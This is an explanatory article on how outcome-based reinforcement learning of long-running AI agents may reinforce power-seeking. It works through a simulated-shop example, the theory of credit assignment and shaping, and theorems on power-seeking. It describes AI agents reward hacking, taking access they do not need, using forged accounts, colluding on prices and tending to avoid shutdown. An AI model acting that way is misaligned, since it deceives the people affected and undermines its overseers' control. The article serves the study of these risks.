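# How delayed rewards and unchecked intermediate steps shape what AI agents learn in long tasks

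## Rewards, episodes and oversight in the training of long-running agents

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by letting it act, scoring the results, and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers use it to train AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a large language model, that work through a task in many steps. Some tasks take hundreds or thousands of steps, and the score often depends only on how the task ended.

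Some AI safety researchers worry about training that scores an agent's results while nobody judges the steps in between. Money, access and influence help with almost any long task, so this training might produce agents that habitually acquire them, sometimes by means their developers would never have approved. Whether it does depends on details of the training that are easy to confuse, and a small example helps to distinguish them.

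### A shop run for a year

Suppose a developer puts an agent in charge of a simulated shop. Each day the agent orders stock, sets prices, pays bills and writes to suppliers. After 365 simulated days, the developer scores the agent only on the shop's bank balance.

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) built a simulated vending-machine business similar to this shop for Andon Labs, an AI testing company. Each task is simple, but a run takes more than 20 million tokens (the words and word-pieces that a language model reads and writes). Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version that lasts a simulated year, adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands, and scores the agent on its money balance at the end. An Andon Labs slide published by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) lists 2,000 turns for a run, compared with 175 or fewer for the other agent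 tests on the slide. Vending-Bench is a test for finished models, whereas the imaginary developer uses the final balance for training.

Long-running agents are trained in a repeating cycle, which *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on an open-source agent named ROME, divides into three stages. First, the agent acts and the environment responds, repeatedly, until the attempt ends. Then a scoring stage assigns a single number to the record of the whole attempt. Finally, the training algorithm uses many of these records and scores to update the model's weights, the internal settings that determine its behaviour, and the cycle restarts with the updated model.

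Some vocabulary goes with this. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action, here a neural network. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, so one year of shopkeeping, after which the shop resets to opening day. The return at any moment is the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

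where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ at 0.99, in Murphy's example, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away counts as 0.86, and one that lies 17 steps away as 0.84.

An outcome reward depends only on the final result of the episode, such as the shop's bank balance in December. Process supervision gives feedback on individual steps, either as well as or instead of the result. With either method, the algorithm has to work out which earlier actions were responsible for a later reward, a problem called credit assignment. For example, a contract the shop signed in March may have raised or lowered its December balance.

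Power here means the ability to reach many different outcomes, through resources, access, influence or continued operation. In the shop, it might be a cash reserve in June, a line of credit, or the password to a wholesaler's ordering system. An agent that acquires these because they raise the December balance is following an instrumental strategy, which is behaviour that helps reach a goal but is not itself the goal. This is not sinister in itself, since any competent shopkeeper keeps a reserve for the same reason.

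Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. For example, an agent that runs a shop and is rewarded for its year-end balance might delay paying every supplier until 1 January. This raises the balance but ruins the shop. Because the next episode starts with a new shop, the damage never reduces the agent's reward.

### Why developers score results

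Despite that loophole, the main attraction of scoring only the balance is that a program can often check a result. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*, contrast reinforcement learning from human feedback with verifiable rewards. In the first, people compare pairs of answers, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. With verifiable rewards, a program runs the unit tests on a piece of code, or compares an answer with the known one, and returns a pass or a fail, so nobody has to collect preferences or train a reward model.

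The Chinese company DeepSeek made the best-known case for this approach in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that was rewarded for a correct final answer, as checked by rule or by test cases, and for laying out the response in the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover, so they deliberately left the content of its reasoning unconstrained and skipped the usual first stage of imitating worked examples. This freedom was part of the approach's appeal, but it also allows a model to learn unwelcome methods.

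The researchers tried a process reward model, a neural network that learns to judge individual steps, and gave three reasons for abandoning it. First, defining a single step in general reasoning is hard. Second, telling whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, the model being trained ends up exploiting the learned judge, so developers must retrain the judge, which takes more resources. The researchers added that their failure did not prove the method unworkable.

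Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, repeat the long-standing complaint that human step labels are too costly to scale easily. The automatic alternative estimates a step's value by sampling ways the attempt could continue, but this takes a great deal of computing, and the estimate may not reflect whether the step was correct.

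Sources disagree somewhat about how easily step judges can be exploited. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates them as harder to hack than outcome judges. This seems to contradict DeepSeek's experience, but the guide compares two learned judges, while DeepSeek's preferred alternative was a program that checks answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists step-level reward hacking as a weakness of process rewards, because if the judge favours plausible-looking steps, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) saw something similar in mathematics training, where a step judge's scores rose while checked correctness stayed flat.

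Agent training uses the same design. In *Environments as Scaffold*, Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026) describe the standard setting, in which tasks often need dozens of steps and each attempt gets one score, typically just success or failure. The algorithm then spreads the resulting credit equally over everything the agent wrote. It learns by comparing several attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from a task if all of them fail. In mathematics, Agrawal and colleagues found that a small model, before training, scored zero on 45.6% of the problems in one standard collection and on 82.9% of those in a harder one. A year in the shop would produce a graded score instead of a success or failure, but still only one number for a run of perhaps 20 million tokens.

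Many developers therefore mix the two kinds of feedback, usually with outcome reward as the basis. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) argues that outcome-only reward leaves most turns without supervision, and presents a training system that adds a judge's score for each turn to the outcome reward. A survey of long-running agents, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), lists several other step-reward methods for agents, including one for software engineering, and reports that the best choice of reward varies with model size. Even DeepSeek's final R1 was trained partly with learned judges for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the harmlessness judge read the model's reasoning as well as its answer. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

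### Four things a developer can vary separately

"Long-horizon training on outcomes" can describe at least four features of a training set-up. In the shop, the developer can change any one of them without changing the others.

The developer could shorten the delay by rewarding the agent each evening for the day's change in the bank balance, instead of giving it one score in December. With γ at 1, the daily rewards add up to the final balance minus the opening cash. Because the opening cash is fixed, both schemes rank every way of running the shop in the same order. Daily rewards therefore make credit assignment easier without making the agent short-sighted.

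The optimisation horizon is the number of steps ahead at which an action's consequences can still affect how training changes that action. Suppose a developer rewards a shop-running agent with each day's takings and sets the discount factor, γ, to 0, which shortens the horizon to a single day. Training then credits Monday's choices only with Monday's takings, so stock bought on Monday to sell on Friday counts as a pure loss. Murphy calls such an agent myopic.

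Values of γ between 0 and 1 can be misleading because their effect depends on the length of each time step. If γ is 0.99 per day, a final balance of $10,000 counts for about $258 on opening day. If γ is 0.99 per turn and the year takes 2,000 turns, it counts for less than a hundredth of a cent, so the agent is trained almost as if opening day did not affect the result. The equal spreading of credit that Yuan and colleagues describe amounts to γ = 1, so the first email in January gets as much credit as the last sale in December. Anything that happens after 31 December is outside the horizon, as long as the next episode starts from scratch.

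The third variable is whether the reward depends on real results or on a judge's opinion of them. The bank balance is a real result within the simulation. The developer could instead have a judge, human or model, grade the business from the agent's annual report. The agent could then earn the same high score by running a good shop or by writing a good report. Rewarding the bank balance avoids that problem but not others, such as the unpaid invoices.

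A judge can also reward an action immediately for its expected long-term consequences, so a short delay before a reward doesn't prove that the reward concerns only short-term results. For example, on the day the agent signs a lease, the judge might grade the lease by how useful it is likely to be in December, many months later.

Intermediate oversight is any inspection of the agent's steps during an episode that can change the episode's reward or stop the episode. For example, an auditor might read the shop's emails every week and take $1,000 off the December score for each fraudulent one. The reward still comes at the end, and the horizon still covers the whole year, but fraud now lowers the reward, which it might not do without the auditor. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) points out that two attempts can earn the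 same outcome reward even though only one of them met the task's explicit conditions along the way. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) similarly notes that an attempt full of errors may still earn its reward if it happens to end in the right answer.

Ranking agents by their final balance can miss misconduct along the way. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which three already trained models ran competing vending businesses for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The final balances do not reveal the price-fixing or the broken deal. The test does not show whether outcome-based training caused either.

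The effect of step feedback also depends on what the judge grades. The step judges in the agent-training papers mostly grade whether a step was correct or made progress on the task. Such a judge could give the highest score to an agent that had just locked a rival out of the only wholesaler in town. This feedback fully counts as process supervision, but it might do nothing to discourage the pursuit of power.

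### The claim as a chain

The worry about power-seeking agents joins four claims together, and any one of them could fail while the others hold.

1. **Long tasks make power useful.** A shop with credit and reliable suppliers can survive a bad month and take advantage of a good one. The evidence that bears on this is largely mathematical: results on when, across many possible goals, the best policy is one that keeps more options open. These results concern ideal policies, and a trained network may be far from ideal.

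2. **Outcome rewards reinforce whatever helped.** If the years in which the agent obtained a line of credit tend to end richer than the others, training makes it more likely to seek credit, although nobody decided to reward that. This is a matter for reinforcement learning theory, which can calculate how a reward at the end changes the probability of each earlier action. The agent must sometimes try the behaviour, however, and the benefit must arrive within the optimisation horizon.

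3. **Unchecked steps let unwanted means through.** Credit that the agent wins with honest accounts and credit that it wins with forged ones do the same for the balance. Controlled experiments are the most direct evidence, because an experimenter can hold the task fixed and vary who inspects what. Incidents in the training of large models bear on whether the problem also arises where nobody set out to produce it.

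4. **What the agent learns carries over to new situations.** Suppose the developer moves the agent from the shop to a hospital's supply department. It might go after credit and passwords there too. It might equally have picked up habits that only make sense in shops, or have learned to do whatever its instructions reward. Here the evidence is of several kinds: arguments about which motives training would favour, the comparison with biological evolution (which selected for reproduction and produced people who want a great many other things), experiments that move trained agents to unfamiliar tasks, and observations of large models at work.

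## How a reward given at the end changes the steps before it

After a simulated year of shopkeeping, the developer has a record of perhaps 2,000 turns and a single number, the bank balance. The training algorithm must use that number to adjust the probability of every action in the record. How it does this determines which kinds of behaviour a final reward can strengthen.

### From one score to many adjustments

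Most algorithms for training language-model agents are policy gradient methods. The policy gives each possible action a probability, which depends on the network's weights. For each action the agent took, the algorithm finds the small change in the weights that would make that action more likely in the same situation. It multiplies this change by a credit, which may be positive or negative, and adds up the results over all actions and attempts. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, write the general form as

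∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) × (Q̂ₜ − bₜ) ]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of action aₜ in situation sₜ, and ∇log π is the change in the weights that raises it. The bracket at the end is the credit, which is Q̂ₜ, an estimate of the reward that follows the action, minus the baseline bₜ, roughly the reward expected regardless of the action. Subtracting a baseline usually makes the adjustment less noisy without changing its average.

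Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train R1, gets the credit by comparison. It runs the same task several times and gives each attempt the credit

A = (R − the group's mean reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

*GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an open-source set of training environments, explains that every turn of the attempt then receives this same credit. If the shop ends the year with more money in one run than in the others in its group, training makes everything the agent did in that run slightly more likely, including its bad purchases.

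An older method, PPO, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict at each point in an attempt how much reward is still to come. Credit can then vary from step to step, and its quality depends on how well the critic predicts.

### Which actions gain on average

Equal credit for every action looks like a recipe for superstition. On average it isn't, and a little algebra shows why.

Take an optional action X that the agent can choose once per attempt, with probability p. Let θ be the log-odds of X, ln(p/(1−p)), which is a convenient stand-in for the network's weights because it can take any value. The expected reward is

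E[R] = p × E[R | X] + (1−p) × E[R | not X]

If the rest of the agent's behaviour stays fixed, a change in θ affects only p, and dp/dθ = p(1−p). Therefore

dE[R]/dθ = p(1−p) × (E[R | X] − E[R | not X])

Training systematically strengthens an action only if attempts that include it earn more reward, on average, than attempts that don't. A useless action doesn't change the expected reward, so the updates to its probability are noise that averages out to zero.

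The factor p(1−p) also affects how quickly a habit grows. It is 0.25 when the agent chooses X half the time and about 0.01 when the agent chooses X once in a hundred attempts, so a rare habit with the same benefit grows about 25 times more slowly at first. An action the agent never tries is not reinforced at all, however much it would have increased the reward.

Now suppose X is taking access the agent does not need, such as the password to a wholesaler's ordering system. The agent attempts a task eight times, succeeding in four attempts (reward 1) and failing in four (reward 0). It takes the access in three of the successes and one of the failures. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each success gets a credit of +1 and each failure gets −1.

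| Attempts | Reward | Credit | Reward with a penalty for X | Credit with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 successes with X | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 success without X | 1 | +1 | 1 | +2 |
| 1 failure with X | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 failures without X | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Net push on X** | | **+2** | | **−2** |

The net push is the sum of the credits over the attempts that include X. Three of these attempts have a credit of +1 and one has −1, so the sum is +2. (Attempts without X also affect its probability, but this sum already accounts for them because the credits in a group add up to zero.) The agent could have done the task without the password, but training pushes it towards taking the password because the attempts with it went better.

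The last two columns show what happens when an inspector subtracts 1 from the reward whenever the agent takes the access. The mean reward is now 0, the standard deviation is still 0.5, and the push on X becomes −2. The one success without the access gets a push of +2, so the agent still learns from doing the job well.

In these eight attempts, X raises the success rate from 25% to 75%, which adds 0.5 to the average reward, so the inspector's penalty must average more than 0.5 to discourage it. If the inspector applies a penalty of 1 only 40% of the time, the penalty averages 0.4, and taking the access still increases the average reward. Inconsistent inspection can therefore slow the habit without reversing it.

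Eight attempts is also a very small sample. If the access had no effect on success and four of the eight attempts happened to include it, at least three of those four would still succeed by chance about 24% of the time, and training would push X up by 2 or more. Chance would push X down by 2 or more equally often, so the changes tend to cancel over many groups. They may not cancel exactly in a finite training run, however, so an agent can end up with some habits that never improved its score.

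All this supports the second link in the chain, that outcome rewards reinforce whatever helped achieve the outcome. It does not show how often power helps, which depends on the mathematics of when more power makes a good outcome more likely.

### Why long tasks yield so little signal

The training signal for an action can be right on average and still be far too weak to learn from. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 50-step task about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). If its attempts are grouped in eights, all eight fail in about 96% of groups. Every credit in such a group is zero, so the agent learns nothing from it.

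Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme case in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*. In a simulated long task with a reward only for the correct final answer, they needed more than 12 million samples to see a single success. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would have roughly the same odds of completing a task of about 155 steps.

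They also derived how quickly the signal weakens as tasks get longer. Suppose a task consists of n points, and the agent reaches each one with probability p once it has met the prerequisites. With a reward only at the end, the signal-to-noise ratio of the policy gradient shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). When p is 0.9, going from 50 points to 100 cuts the ratio by a factor of about 14. The ratio grows only with the square root of the number of attempts averaged, so making up the loss would take nearly 200 times as many attempts.

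Their experiments show a similar decline. They trained a small model on synthetic mathematics problems of adjustable length. After 400 million tokens of training on final answers alone, the model solved 68.4% of problems at a length setting of 8, up from 13.4% before training. At a setting of 24, it solved 9.1%, up from 5.6%.

Agents show the problem on much shorter tasks. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with GRPO on household chores in a text-based simulator. The model succeeded at 76.7% of tasks that need four steps or fewer, but at 53.5% of tasks that need more than seven. During training, 39% to 47% of attempts completed part of the task before failing, and received the same zero reward as attempts that achieved nothing.

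The researchers also looked at cases where the agent took the same action in an identical situation in several attempts. At the peak, more than 40% of these actions received positive credit in one attempt and negative credit in another, because later steps had gone differently. This noise means that picking up the right saucepan counts as a mistake if the agent later puts it in the wrong cupboard.

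Jiang and colleagues trace some of the noise to GRPO's baseline, the group's average result, which the method compares with every step. An agent's chance of success changes during an attempt. After a successful web search, for instance, it is much more likely to find the right answer, but GRPO still compares its later steps with the chance it had at the start. In their search experiment, this mismatch could get worse as they allowed more turns. In extreme cases, subtracting such a baseline makes the gradient noisier than using no baseline.

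The shop's graded score makes it a gentler case than these pass-or-fail tasks, because a group of bad years still yields a ranking.

### Paying the same reward sooner

If delaying the reward causes problems, the developer could reward the agent along the way, but carelessly chosen rewards can backfire. In the 1990s, researchers teaching an agent to ride a bicycle rewarded it for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

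Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each situation. In the shop it might be a forecast of the December balance. Whenever the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, add the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When γ is 1, the extra rewards over an episode are (Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + …, and everything cancels except the last potential minus the first. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds the condition that the potential must be zero wherever an episode can end. The extra rewards then total −Φ₀, which depends only on where the agent started, so they don't change which policy is best or how the others rank.

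A cyclist that rides in a circle now loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. When γ is below 1, single steps around the loop can still earn positive rewards, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but the discounted total is the same constant for every policy, so riding in circles cannot raise it.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* examines this kind of shaping in agents that learn by estimating each action's value. An agent that receives the shaping rewards makes exactly the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its estimates. Shaping therefore speeds up learning when the potential is a good forecast and may slow it down when the forecast is bad.

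Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that only a difference in potentials is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, unless the developer knows more about the environment. A penalty on unauthorised access is meant to change the best policy. If an auditor takes $1,000 off the agent's score in March for a forged invoice and refunds it at the end of December, the fine is a difference in potentials and the best policy stays the same, so the fine must not be refunded if it is to change the agent's best policy.

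Another approach is to divide the final reward among the steps that led to it. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains a network on completed episodes to predict the final return from the sequence of situations and actions. Each step then receives the amount by which it changed the prediction. These rewards add up to the original return, and the researchers proved that the best policies stay the same. Their algorithms assume no discounting (γ = 1). In the ideal version, each step's expected reward is the change in the expected final return, and the expected total of all later rewards is zero.

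Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that the number of updates needed by temporal-difference learning, a standard method that passes value estimates back from one step to the previous one, grows exponentially with the delay. Potential-based shaping may not solve this problem, because the original reward still arrives at the end. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, their method, RUDDER, learned exponentially faster than either method.

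In the shop example, the agent obtains a line of credit in March, and the predicted December balance rises by $800. Under redistribution, the agent receives a reward of $800 that same day. The incentive to get credit is exactly as large as before, but it is much easier to learn without the delay. If the agent got the credit with forged accounts, it would receive the same $800.

So the length of the delay does not in itself determine whether an agent has a motive to acquire resources. These theorems are about the best policy, however. A network in the middle of training can be far from that policy, and two reward schedules with the same best policy may leave it behaving differently when training stops.

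### What a discount factor changes

Unlike delay, discounting can change which behaviour is best. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which a small language model had to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the model received feedback on whether the number was higher or lower. The most efficient strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess.

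When the researchers trained the model with smaller values of γ, it took fewer turns and converged on the five or six that binary search needs. Smaller values favor shorter games because they discount later rewards more. If a correct guess earns 1 and γ is 0.9, finding the number on the sixth guess is worth 0.59 at the start of the game, and finding it on the twelfth is worth 0.31. With γ at 1, both are worth 1, so finishing sooner has no advantage.

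The same arithmetic applies to unneeded access. If γ is 1, a useless step costs nothing, so its average push is zero. If γ is 0.99 and the step delays the final reward by one turn, it costs the agent 1% of that reward, and training weakly discourages it. (This does not work for a shop that closes its books on 31 December whatever the agent does.)

Discounting also lowers the value of investments that pay off slowly. Suppose a supplier relationship costs $10 now and returns $30 later. With γ at 0.99 per turn, the relationship is worth having only if the $30 arrives within about 109 turns, whereas with γ at 1 it is worth having as long as the $30 arrives before the episode ends.

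Training for language-model agents mostly uses γ = 1, which gives full weight to distant consequences within an episode. Jiang and colleagues describe this as typical when a program checks the final result. Liu and colleagues explain that the usual way of applying GRPO to long interactions makes it unavoidable, because the algorithm treats the whole interaction as one action with one reward. Developers who want quick agents sometimes limit the number of turns instead of lowering γ.

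### How much a final score can teach

Developers had good reason to think that, even with enough data, an agent could not learn as much from final scores as from a score for every step. The difficulty appeared to be coverage, because judging a new policy from old attempts would require data containing attempts like the ones the new policy would make, from beginning to end.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, showed that a much weaker condition is enough. They consider a fixed collection of attempts, each with only a total reward. The method has three steps:

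1. Fit a function that assigns a reward to every step, choosing it so that the step rewards add up as closely as possible to the recorded totals.
2. Use this function to fill in the missing step rewards.
3. Pass the completed data to any algorithm that learns from step rewards.

The error this introduces is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C / N)

where H is the number of steps and N the number of attempts, leaving out a factor for how many reward functions the learner has to choose from. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some situation and how often that combination appears in the data.

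A task with 50 yes-or-no choices, where earlier choices do not affect later situations, illustrates the improvement. If the data come from coin flips, a particular sequence of 50 choices turns up about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so no practical dataset could cover every sequence. But each single choice turns up in half of the attempts, so C is 2. Jia and colleagues conclude that if step scores work better in practice, the cause is probably a weakness in the algorithms and not a lack of information in the outcomes.

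That result is strong, but its conditions are demanding. The true step rewards must be among the functions the learner considers. In a shop, earlier choices do affect later situations, so some combinations may be missing from the data, and then C has no limit. The number of attempts that guarantees a given accuracy also grows with the cube of the number of steps, which is 125,000 for 50 steps and 8 billion for 2,000. These cubes are factors in an upper bound, so a real task might need far fewer attempts.

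An agent in training usually gathers its own data, and the theoretical results for this case are more mixed. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) developed an algorithm that explores using only final rewards. If a fixed dataset could cover every policy the agent might adopt, the algorithm needs only about H times as many episodes as a comparable method with step rewards.

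They also constructed a family of environments where the equivalence fails badly. Each episode lasts two steps, and the learner already knows how actions lead from one situation to the next, but not the reward, which depends on d hidden numbers. When the learner sees a reward after each step, a known algorithm needs roughly d² episodes to reach a given accuracy. When it sees only the total reward, any algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with d.

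The two findings are compatible. Step rewards let the learner exploit the neat structure of the reward and skip most of the search. When the learner sees only the sum of those rewards, it can't do this, and the problem becomes as hard as finding a small target in a d-dimensional space where nearly every guess earns the same reward. Task length doesn't cause this difficulty, since these episodes have only two steps.

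These results suggest that final scores can contain enough information to identify a step deep inside a long task that helped raise the score, whether or not the developer would approve of it. In other environments, the same training would not find such steps in any realistic time, so the agent would learn neither the task nor the unwanted habit.

### Step credit computed from outcomes

Many methods published in 2026 give each step its own credit, but they mostly do this by dividing up the reward for the final outcome rather than by supervising the agent's conduct.

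An action's advantage is the difference between the expected final reward after that action and the average for the situation. Jia and colleagues proved that the advantages under any policy can serve as ideal step rewards. Developers can estimate them by sampling continuations of an attempt, without examining the step itself.

*From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to predict the probability that the agent will complete the task. An action's credit comes from the change in this prediction, including changes over the next few steps. If obtaining a password raises the predicted chance of success from 50% to 60%, that step contributes +0.10, whether the wholesaler issued the password or the agent guessed it. The researchers had found that ordinary critics did little better than chance at identifying the better of two actions when the decision was far from the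 end of the task. Their method raised success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points over the methods they compared it with.

Jiang and colleagues start from a collection of successful attempts. Their method converts each action and its situation into a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together, then gives more credit to actions that resemble those in the successes. In the example with eight attempts, the agent took the unneeded access in three out of four successes but in only half of all attempts, so a method like this would tend to mark the access as a good step.

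Two other methods use information beyond the final result. Wang and colleagues divide each attempt at milestones that the simulator can detect, such as picking up an object or finishing heating it, and reward the steps that lead to each one. This raised success on the longest chores from 53.5% to 92.9%. Fu and colleagues take a list of intermediate results from a worked solution and give partial credit for each one the agent reaches. In their mathematics experiment, the model solved 19.1% of problems at the longest setting, about twice the rate of a model rewarded only for final answers, but it did slightly worse on the shortest problems.

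Partial credit of this sort can change which policies are best. Fu and colleagues give full credit to any attempt that reaches the final answer, and they proved that the best policies are then the same as with outcome reward. The proof assumes that some policy can reach the answer almost every time. If none can, an agent that reliably completes nine points out of ten but never finishes might outscore one that finishes half the time and completes no points the other half.

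Both methods check whether the agent reached a milestone, but not how. Fu and colleagues intend this because it leaves the agent free to find better routes than the worked solution. A developer could write acceptable means into the milestones, for example by rewarding access only when the agent had applied for it, but someone would have to judge which conduct is acceptable.

*Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that explicitly gives the outcome priority. A language model reads the successful attempts in a group and extracts guidance, such as which steps must come first. The method then shifts credit within each attempt towards the actions that this guidance supports. It does this with weights that are always positive and average 1, so they cannot change the sign of the credit that GRPO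 assigned. Every step in a successful attempt therefore still receives positive credit, and the guidance can only reduce the credit for an unneeded password, not make it negative. Across three sets of tasks and three models, the method improved on GRPO by an average of 10.6%.

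## When more power makes a good outcome more likely: the mathematical results

Training strengthens a habit such as taking the wholesaler's password only if the attempts that include it earn more reward on average. According to a well-known argument, habits that gain power should usually meet this condition. Money, access and continued operation help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals should all have reason to seek them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) credits this idea, called instrumental convergence, chiefly to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. Since 2015, several researchers have tried to turn it into theorems.

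### A hub with several exits

Suppose the shop's agent can either sign an exclusive contract with one supplier today, or spend today opening an account at a wholesale market and sign with any of k suppliers there tomorrow. The market is a hub, a state that gives no reward itself but leads to several end states. Each contract gives a reward between 0 and 1. The rewards are independent, every value is equally likely, and the agent knows them all before it chooses.

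Let U be the reward for today's contract and M the highest reward available at the market. The market is better if γM is greater than U. Since U is uniform, the chance of this for a given M is γM, and the average of the highest of k uniform draws is k/(k+1). Therefore

P(hub is better) = γk/(k+1)

| Suppliers at the market (k) | γ = 1 | γ = 2/3 | γ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33.3% | 25% |
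| 3 | 75% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 60% | 45% |
| 99 | 99% | 66% | 49.5% |

When the discount factor γ is 1/2, the market is the better choice at most half the time, however many suppliers it has. A longer delay has the same effect as heavier discounting. When γ is 0.99, a market with three suppliers is the better choice less than half the time once it takes 41 extra steps to reach a contract. If the episode ends before the market reaches a contract, the market is worth nothing.

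The assumptions about rewards matter just as much. If the three suppliers at the market sell identical goods at identical prices, they count as one, and the probability that the market is better falls from 3γ/4 to γ/2. If every contract is worth between 0.9 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the gain from a wider choice never exceeds the loss from waiting a day, so the market is never better.

The 75% is also a share of possible reward functions, and a real agent has only one. If the developer sets the reward at 1 for today's contract and 0 for all the others, the agent should sign today, however many suppliers the market has.

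### What holds for most reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, extended this kind of counting to any environment with finitely many states and actions. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is an average over a range of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change where it already is. The factor in front stops power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In this model, an agent in an end state stays there and collects that state's reward at every later step, which leaves the percentages in the table unchanged. A signed contract then has power 1/2, and a market with three suppliers has power 3/4.

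"Most reward functions" has a precise meaning in this work. Shuffling a reward function's values among the states in every possible way produces a set of reward functions. One action "tends to be optimal" over another if, in every such set, it is better for at least as many reward functions as the other action is. "Most" therefore guarantees at least half of each set, counting ties in the action's favour. Every reward function in a set counts equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers are likelier to write some than others.

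Some of the theorems hold for every value of γ, but they require a strict symmetry. One action must offer an exact copy of the futures that the other action offers, including their timing. The market does not meet this condition because its contracts arrive a day late.

A weaker condition is enough when the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, the limiting case in which γ reaches 1. Only the states where the agent can settle in the long run then matter, not the steps taken to reach them. Turner and colleagues also proved that power varies continuously with γ, so an action that gains strictly more power at γ = 1 also gains more when γ is close enough to 1. They left open whether the same is true of which action is optimal for more reward functions.

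The result about shutdown follows from the γ = 1 case. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, while most environments have several other places where an agent can settle. For most reward functions one of those other places is best, so an agent that maximises average reward tends to avoid being shut down. This doesn't depend on an instinct for survival. The same theorem implies that a robot tends not to idle forever in the exact centre of a room, because the centre is also only one of many places to settle.

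Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that when γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. They did prove that an action leading to more power can be the worse choice for most reward functions. In one of their small environments, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second action is better for two thirds of reward functions. This can happen because power measures how much reward an agent could get on average, whereas the vote only counts how many reward functions favor each action. Likewise, when γ is 1/2, the market has more power than a signed contract but is the worse choice 62.5% of the time.

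### Agents that fall short of optimal

Trained networks are rarely optimal, so theorems that assume optimal decisions have limited use. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its target, such as its reward function, can change which kind of outcome it brings about.

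Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once, or survive and eat either a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death has the highest value in two of them, and survival is best in the other four. Swapping the value of death with that of either fruit turns each of the first two assignments into one where survival is best. In general, if every target (here, an assignment of values) that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has n distinct shuffled versions that lead to the larger set, at least n times as many targets favour the larger set as the smaller.

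This counting works for agents that usually pick the best outcome, pick the best of a few random draws, or minimise their reward. It also works for a satisficer, which accepts any outcome above a threshold. With the threshold at 3, a satisficing Pac-Man always survives under two of the six assignments and survives half the time under the other four. Even an agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two times out of three, so an agent can "seek" power in this sense without planning to or wanting power.

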